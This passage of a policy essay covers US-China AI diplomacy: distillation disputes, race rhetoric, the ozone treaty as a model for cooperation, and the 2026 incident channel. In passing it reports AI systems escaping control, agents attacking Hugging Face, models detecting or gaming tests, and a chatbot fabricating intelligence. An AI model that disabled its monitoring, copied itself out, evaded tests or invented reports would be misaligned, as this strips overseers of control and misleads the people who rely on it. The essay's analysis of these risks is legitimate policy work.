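To distil a model, a developer sends many questions to a stronger one and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The developer's model gains some of the stronger model's skill at a fraction of the cost. Companies often distil their own models. The dispute is over Chinese companies distilling American models without permission.

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K3. Within days American officials accused it of distilling the model from Anthropic's Fable 5, and Bessent threatened sanctions. The Commerce Department was also investigating whether Moonshot and other firms had obtained advanced American chips illegally. Moonshot didn't answer Reuters' request for comment. Chinese officials have rejected such accusations as groundless, and CCTV said in its September post that Washington should investigate its own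 companies, including Anthropic, before asking China to restrict its models.

The affair added to American sceptics' distrust of Beijing's calls to share AI, which seemed to them like a way to get whatever Chinese companies hadn't already taken without permission. Chinese sceptics thought Washington was using safety to serve commercial interests, because the accusation followed a strong Chinese release and protected American sales. CTV News reports that Chinese models accounted for about 60 per cent of American companies' usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied Washington against these cheaper rivals. David Sacks, the White House adviser, agreed with the Chinese sceptics about commercial motives, saying that the leading American laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition".

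Both sides infer too much from the distillation accusation. A company that wants a good model cheaply will copy a better one whether or not Xi fears losing control of AI, so distillation is weak evidence about whether China's safety appeals are sincere. It is better evidence about compliance, because if Beijing knew of the copying and allowed it, it may be equally tolerant of companies that break a safety agreement. Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make the accusation false. An independent examiner with access to Anthropic's account records and Moonshot's training data could probably determine whether it is true, but neither company has much reason to open its files to the other side.

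The accusation also fits poorly with the fear that China would overtake the United States during an American pause. If Chinese laboratories depend on copying American models, they might catch up during a pause, but they would then have no newer American models to copy and would have to get ahead on their own.

### Who benefits from the race

The claim that China will not slow down is useful to American companies that oppose regulation. Transformer traces this use to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models. According to the site, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its 2025 advice to the government on AI policy, OpenAI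 mentioned China more than 30 times and used the race to argue for measures such as relaxing copyright restrictions on training data.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up oversight of AI to win the race. Abiri replies that moving faster gives a country only a brief lead, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Like the Stanford figure that Qi cited, this one may understate how far ahead America is in time. China's own conduct is a better answer to the companies. Sheehan finds that China's many AI rules did not dramatically slow innovation, so even if China refuses to pause, that doesn't prove that America must leave AI unregulated.

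Companies also disagree about how America can win the race. Anthropic says America must stop selling chips to China, while the chip designer Nvidia says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both companies would presumably warn about China whatever China was doing, so by the updating rule their warnings are poor evidence about it. Bessent's prediction could still be right, and some people who share it, such as Blumenthal, also want stricter rules for American companies. The critics have ties to AI companies too. Transformer discloses that its main funder once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic.

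Talk of a race may also weaken the people in China whom Americans most want to win the argument over AI safety. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at the 2025 conference in Shanghai when Washington published its AI Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

### What would count as evidence

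Since China's documents cost it so little, Washington can learn more from how Beijing responds when safety and advantage pull in different directions.

| Situation | Beijing fears the danger and seeks no advantage | Beijing fears the danger and wants to catch up | Beijing only wants to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington offers joint safety tests but no chips | Accepts | Bargains, then probably accepts | Loses interest |
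| A Chinese open-weight model fails a danger test | Withholds it from everyone | Withholds it if American companies face the same rule | Releases it, or keeps it from foreigners only |
| A Chinese laboratory has a serious accident | Reports it | Reports it in confidence | Hides it |
| Washington proposes limits on both countries, with inspectors | Accepts | Accepts if the terms let it narrow the gap | Refuses, or signs and cheats |

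Some of these tests are much harder to pass than others. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Beijing fears the danger. Suppose also that Beijing would send technical experts to talks nine times in ten if it were afraid, but might send them six times in ten if it were scheming, just to learn something. Sending experts should then raise Washington's estimate only to 39 per cent, while failing to send them should lower it to about 10 per cent. This is why the 2024 talks count against China, even though they were only one meeting.

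Reporting an accident would be strong evidence that Beijing is fearful, while silence would be weaker evidence that it is scheming. A fearful Beijing might report an accident half the time, and a scheming one only one time in twenty. If so, an observer who starts out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that Beijing is fearful should raise that to 81 per cent after a report, but lower it only to 18 per cent after silence about a known accident. Beijing may soon have a chance to provide this evidence, since the two governments have agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents.

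The test of open-weight models will need careful interpretation. CTV News reported that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to Chinese models in retaliation for American measures. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another DigiChina contributor, can't tell whether the talk of restrictions comes from fear of AI or fear of leaking technology. A ban that applied only to foreigners would fit either motive. If Beijing also kept a dangerous model from Chinese developers, it would give up business at home as well as influence abroad, which is hard to explain unless it believed the warning.

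Whether Beijing fears the dangers of AI matters more than whether it also wants to catch up. A government that fears them has its own reason to keep a safety agreement, even if it repeatedly asks for chips.

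## Can rivals cooperate before they trust each other's warnings?

Belmark's ministers could argue for years about whether Arvia is sincere while the microbe kept mutating. They might do better to look for terms worth accepting even if Arvia is exaggerating. They could also turn to scientists whom neither government controls, or wait to see whether Arvia holds back first. Governments have tried all three approaches, and looking for such terms has the best record.

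### A treaty that doubters could sign

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were drifting into the stratosphere and destroying the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The danger was shared because CFCs did the same damage wherever they were released. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, while the European Community did much less. When the United States pressed for deep worldwide cuts in the mid-1980s, many Europeans suspected a commercial motive. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalls in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that European industrialists thought American companies had secretly developed substitutes and wanted a treaty to help sell them.

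DuPont, the largest producer, seemed to confirm this when it backed international limits in September 1986, but it had largely dropped its search for substitutes around 1980 because they would have cost more and nobody had to buy them. Its commercial motive was that American producers expected their own government to restrict them and wanted European competitors under the same rules. The Americans therefore had mixed motives for their appeal, as did the European companies that exported CFCs for resisting it.

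Twenty-four countries and the European Community nevertheless signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. They agreed to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the century. The Americans had wanted a cut of about 95 per cent, and the Europeans had at first offered little more than a cap. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but nobody had yet established its cause, and the negotiators chose not to take it into account.

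The Montreal Protocol required little agreement about the danger because protection was so cheap. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites Environmental Protection Agency estimates that put the treaty's benefits to the United States at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, and its cost at about $21 billion. An American who thought the benefits would be only 1 per cent of that estimate would still have expected $36 billion in return for $21 billion. The same estimates put the benefit of acting alone at about $1.4 trillion, so the United States would have gained even if every other country had cheated. European costs and benefits differed, but a European who thought the Americans were exaggerating tenfold could still have found the treaty worthwhile.

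The Montreal Protocol's trade rules gave doubters another reason to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out would lose customers whatever its government thought of the science. Members could also tighten the limits as the evidence improved, without negotiating a new treaty each time. In March 1988 an international panel found that ozone was thinning well beyond Antarctica, and within weeks DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 the members agreed to end production by 2000 and set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. China joined the following year.

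Members report their own production, but air measurements can be used to check their reports. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although governments reported almost no production. A second team used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the rise to eastern China, so nobody had to decide whether Beijing had been sincere when it joined the treaty. Chinese authorities then cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell.

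AI lacks most of these advantages. Refrigerators still keep food cold with a new coolant, but a country that slows its AI research gives up some of what it wanted from AI. CFCs gave nobody a military advantage, so relative gains mattered mainly to companies. Countries can't detect a neighbour's training run by sampling the air. CFC science moved slowly enough to be reviewed every few years, while the best AI models may change several times between two meetings.

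A country could escape the ozone treaty's import ban by joining and complying, but Washington has not offered to lift its chip export controls if China makes its AI safe. The controls therefore punish China without rewarding it for cooperating. A rule closer to the ozone treaty's would give both countries' companies access to monitored chips if they obeyed the same limits, but it would also require Washington to sell China chips it now wants to withhold.

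Rivals can still adopt limits that depend on later evidence. In the original figures for Arvia and Belmark, a halt costs each country 20 and Belmark thinks it worth only 10. Suppose the two governments agree to halt only if a test they have designed together shows the strain spreading in open fields. After such a result, both would value the halt at 100, so each would gain 80 from it. Arvia thinks the result 60 per cent likely and expects to gain 48 from the agreement. Belmark thinks it 5 per cent likely and expects to gain 4, and it can sign because it doubts that it will ever have to halt.

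For AI, the test might be whether a model can disable its own monitoring and copy itself to another machine. Agreeing in advance would stop each government from reinterpreting the result after seeing whom it hurt. But either government could avoid running the test or train its models to pass, and the government that was behind would still lose its chance to catch up. The result might also come too late if a model capable of failing the test could escape during it.

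### Scientists neither government commands

A joint test needs people whom both sides believe. Americans in the 1986 survey thought much better of Gorbachev's disarmament plan when told it came from neutral analysts, so rivals might discount a warning much less if it came from an international panel.

The International AI Safety Report is the largest attempt. It grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England, and Yoshua Bengio leads it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and a panel nominated by about 30 countries and international organisations advised them. Time reported that the second edition's supporters included China, Britain and the European Union, but that the United States, which had backed the first, declined to back it.

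Beijing's support is weak evidence of concern, because the report recommends no policies and supporting it commits a government to nothing. Washington's refusal is also weak evidence about the science, since the Trump administration had opposed international control of AI for other reasons. The report itself leaves room for doubt. It found that models were increasingly able to tell a test from real use, which makes tests less reliable. But the report, written five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, also judged that systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for a serious loss of control, and said that experts disagree about how likely one is.

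The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting in Singapore in April 2025. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended, including researchers from American companies, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They agreed on three areas of work: assessing risks, building systems that behave as intended, and keeping control of systems already in use. They also argued that competitors have reason to share some safety research, as rival aircraft makers do. The list is sensible for scientists who want to work together, but no government promised to follow it.

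Unofficial meetings have gone further. Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing in March 2024 and proposed "red lines" for AI. They said, for example, that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Many of the same people met again in Shanghai in July 2025 and in London in April 2026. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua have also run talks on AI and national security since 2019, and experts at a Brookings event in October discussed how to make the official dialogue work, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

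It is hard to show that any of this changed what either government did. Neither has adopted the red lines. The best case for influence is in China, where official frameworks now describe loss of control in terms close to the scientists' own. In October 2026 Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, consulted people including a central participant in the unofficial talks and reported that cooperation looked more likely than it had a few months before. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* argued that the two governments should first agree on which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. The scientists had been working on that question since at least 2024. But officials could have arrived at the question without them, and as with the Pugwash meetings on missile defence, there is little record of what the scientists told anyone in power.

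These panels also have less independent evidence than one might expect from their membership. The seismologists in Kazakhstan in 1986 had their own instruments. The Geneva experts of 1958 had measurements from only one underground explosion, but both delegations could examine them. An international panel on AI can read published papers and test released models, but the most worrying results may be held inside a few American companies. Chinese members can't tell what those companies have left out, and American members have the same problem with Chinese laboratories. A panel would be more useful to a distrustful government if its members could run the same test on unreleased models in both countries, but neither government has offered to allow this.

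### Going first

Arvia could also stop its own trials and hope that Belmark draws the right conclusion. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine a related problem for the United States. If China came to believe that AI would soon give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to get its way everywhere and keep doing so, China might attack first to prevent it, even at the risk of nuclear war. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show that it would not use such power to threaten China's survival. A country could exercise this kind of restraint while building AI at full speed, so it differs from pacing, but making it credible involves similar difficulties.

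A country may keep a promise today but break it once it becomes more powerful. Suppose America publicly promises to respect China's sovereignty, and breaking that promise would do 50 units of damage to its reputation. If America could gain only 20 units by exploiting China today, even a government that planned to exploit China later would keep the promise. If powerful AI later raised the gain to 500, the same government would break it. China therefore learns little from America's good behaviour now. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They add that American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, and that foreign governments can punish a country only if it still needs them later.

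They call the other main difficulty the "type shift problem". Most theories of costly signals assume that a state's character stays the same, but governments change, and leaders may change once they hold power. Suppose Washington persuades Beijing that the current US leaders are 90 per cent likely to be restrained. If each of the next two elections has a 20 per cent chance of replacing restrained leaders with aggressive ones, and aggressive leaders are never replaced by restrained ones, Beijing should expect only a 58 per cent chance that US leaders will be restrained after both elections. Reagan's offer to share missile defences faced the same problem.

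The task is easier if Chinese leaders are unsure of the danger. Suppose they think there is a 30 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that America would get it if so, and a 40 per cent chance that America would then use it against China's survival. The chance of all three is 6 per cent. If American reassurance halved the last figure, even without winning complete trust, the overall chance would fall to 3 per cent. That could matter a great deal if Chinese leaders would consider a preventive attack at 5 per cent.

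Patell and Guest also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it difficult or impossible for America to threaten its rivals' survival. These would deal with both problems, since a later president couldn't misuse a power that no longer existed. But they are the hardest guarantees to provide, because the paper's more speculative ideas depend partly on technology that does not exist, and China would have to be able to check that America had given the power up.

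OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were a small, accidental trial of one company pausing before its rivals. In August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training where a model learns from rewards. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI described the episode in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and said that frontier training now runs without live internet access.

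The pause conceded very little to China. If the American lead is eight months, an 11-day stop by every American laboratory would have reduced it by less than 5 per cent, and only OpenAI stopped. OpenAI also needed to contain its model whatever China did, and Beijing couldn't check that the work had stopped. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons had the last two weaknesses as well, and it failed to convince Soviet scientists.

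The pauses are more useful as evidence of what OpenAI believes. If OpenAI had thought the danger imaginary, it would hardly have left its most valuable models idle to impress Chinese officials who had no part in the decision. In Jervis's terms, the September pause was closer to an index than a signal. Someone in Beijing could reasonably conclude from it that OpenAI's managers were worried about controlling their models, without concluding that America would ever give up its lead.

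No Chinese laboratory is known to have paused in response, and on 2 December Gao Wen was still saying that development came first. This does not prove that unilateral restraint can't work, because OpenAI didn't ask China for anything or offer it anything. Beijing may also have had trouble telling whether the restraint was OpenAI's or America's. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. Someone who thinks that way might see a company's pause as America's. But Trump was rejecting a slowdown that same month, and a rival company could have used the 11 days to overtake OpenAI.

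### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have been talking about AI, on and off, since May 2024, when officials met in Geneva. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) compares the separate summaries they issued. Both sides called the talks constructive, but Washington said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and Beijing said it had taken a stern line on American restrictions. McGuire blames Chinese diplomats for turning a safety meeting into an argument about chips, but both delegations evidently came with a grievance.

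In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They could agree on this without trusting each other, because neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war and the promise ruled out nothing that either was known to be planning. The promise doesn't cover AI systems that inform the decision. If one misread radar data and reported incoming missiles to a general, the general's country would still be keeping the promise as long as a person gave the order to fire. Neither government has offered the other a way to check that it is keeping the promise.

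When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to build a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Concrete steps on AI followed in September, when negotiators held what China's commerce ministry called the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). This made AI safety the responsibility of people who also bargain over tariffs and soybeans. They can get a quick decision from their leaders, but they also have more opportunity to trade safety for something else. A commentary republished by Huxiu says the American trade representative kept chip controls off the agenda.

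According to Xinhua's Chinese-language account, Xi proposed at the White House on 24 September to continue the dialogue and guard together against the misuse of AI, and Trump called AI a matter for the future of humanity. Two days later both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next round of the dialogue was due in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. But they didn't say which incidents would justify using the AI channel or what each would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

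The Huxiu commentary links the channel to a story that CNN published on 18 September. That spring, during the war with Iran, an American military analyst had reportedly used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report saying the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and found it had no basis. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it didn't know of the incident.

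The commentator notes that the trade negotiators met two days after the story appeared. Neither government has connected the story to the talks, and two days is little time to devise a new channel and propose it. With such a channel, an American officer could have asked about the ship, or explained the boarding before China took it for an attack. It is doubtful that an officer would have done either, because the Americans thought they had good intelligence and would not have wanted to warn the ship.

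Yuyuan Tantian reported in October that the September negotiators had run short of time and left the details for November. The two sides still had to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what would happen to a government that stayed silent. On 10 November, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Scott Bessent said the dialogue would help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He described the agreement on the channel as settled, but the exchange of testing methods only as something he expected.

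Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to China's official report, published in Chinese by Xinhua, Xi called for coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump suggested cooperation on "super intelligence", farm goods and energy. They also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives no details on AI in its description of the plan. Trump meanwhile warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

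The next day Bessent went further, saying in an interview that the presidents had agreed people should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He then said that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. The first promise would cover a drone choosing a target, while the last might cover only the order to start a campaign. China's official report mentions no agreement on military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

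The November session of the dialogue probably was delayed or took place without an announcement. On 24 November, Abiri still described it in the Chinese business magazine Caixin only as scheduled for that month, and by early December neither government appears to have reported holding it. Officials may have discussed AI around the Shenzhen summit and counted that as the session. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

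| Step | What the two sides agreed | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | People should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | In force as a political promise, with no way to check it |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Talks on risks and benefits, with a round in November | One round held within the trade talks; no public report of the November round |
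| Incident channel, September 2026 | A direct line for AI incidents | No published rules and no known use |
| Military crisis communications, September 2026 | To sign a memorandum | No published terms |
| Military decisions, November 2026 | By Bessent's account, people must be involved | Scope unclear; absent from China's official report |

Both governments gave up very little by taking these steps, which is partly why they could take them. The American Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips in the same week as the Shenzhen summit, and the summit went ahead. The two sides seem able to keep a narrow agreement on accidents separate from their wider contest, though no accident has tested this yet.

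### A warning over the incident channel

Some kinds of message sent over an incident channel are much easier to believe than others. Suppose an AI system on American servers breaks into Chinese power companies, and Beijing at first puts the chance of an accident at 20 per cent. Washington then calls to say it was an accident. It would say this nine times in ten after a real accident, but it might also say it six times in ten after a deliberate attack, since a runaway AI is a convenient excuse. By the updating rule, the call should raise Beijing's estimate only to 27 per cent.

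Washington might instead call before Beijing has noticed anything and name the machines to disconnect. After a real accident it might manage this only half the time, because it would have to discover the problem first. An attacker would expose its own operation perhaps one time in twenty. The call should therefore raise Beijing's estimate that the intrusion was an accident to 71 per cent. Chinese engineers could also inspect the machines. If they found the intruder where the Americans had said it would be, they could stop it without deciding whether Washington was honest.

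Johnson sent Kosygin a message of this sort over the Moscow–Washington hotline on 8 June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war. Israeli forces had attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship off the Egyptian coast, and American carrier aircraft took off towards it. Johnson told Kosygin that they were going only to investigate. Soviet ships were watching the American fleet, so a lie would have been risky, and Kosygin passed the message to Cairo. He had acted on a specific claim about some aircraft, but when the two men met at Glassboro two weeks later, he distrusted Johnson's more general argument about missile defence and the arms race and wouldn't accept it.

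The receiver of a broad warning over the AI channel, such as "your laboratory's next model may escape", would ask who gained from it, as with any other safety appeal. American officials already think of some Chinese models as weapons. In the same interview in which he praised the Shenzhen agreement, Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If Beijing reported that one of those models had escaped, he would have to decide whether it was admitting an accident or covering for a deliberate attack.

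The receiver also has to answer when the other side calls. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and Beijing refused. Huxiu's commentary says that the Chinese side had not clearly named anyone to run the AI channel, and that the two governments hadn't settled who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security. If each sender decides alone, it can keep an embarrassing accident to itself. But a receiver that can demand an explanation whenever it suspects an accident can use the channel to pry into the other side's laboratories.

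Governments will often be the last to learn of an accident. OpenAI's agents used their message board for about five days in July, and an official in Washington could have warned Beijing about them only if the company had noticed and reported them in time. A California law passed in 2025 generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Unless companies must report faster, governments may be able to warn each other only after an accident is over. Abiri argues in Caixin that because incident reports begin after something has gone wrong, the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

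The two governments could start by reporting small failures to each other. If Beijing repeatedly received accurate reports of minor American accidents and could confirm them, it would have some basis for judging a later call about a serious danger. As in Kydd's two-round model, however, a government planning one large deception could still report small failures honestly first. The record would therefore be more convincing if it included a few accidents that the sender had strong reasons to hide.
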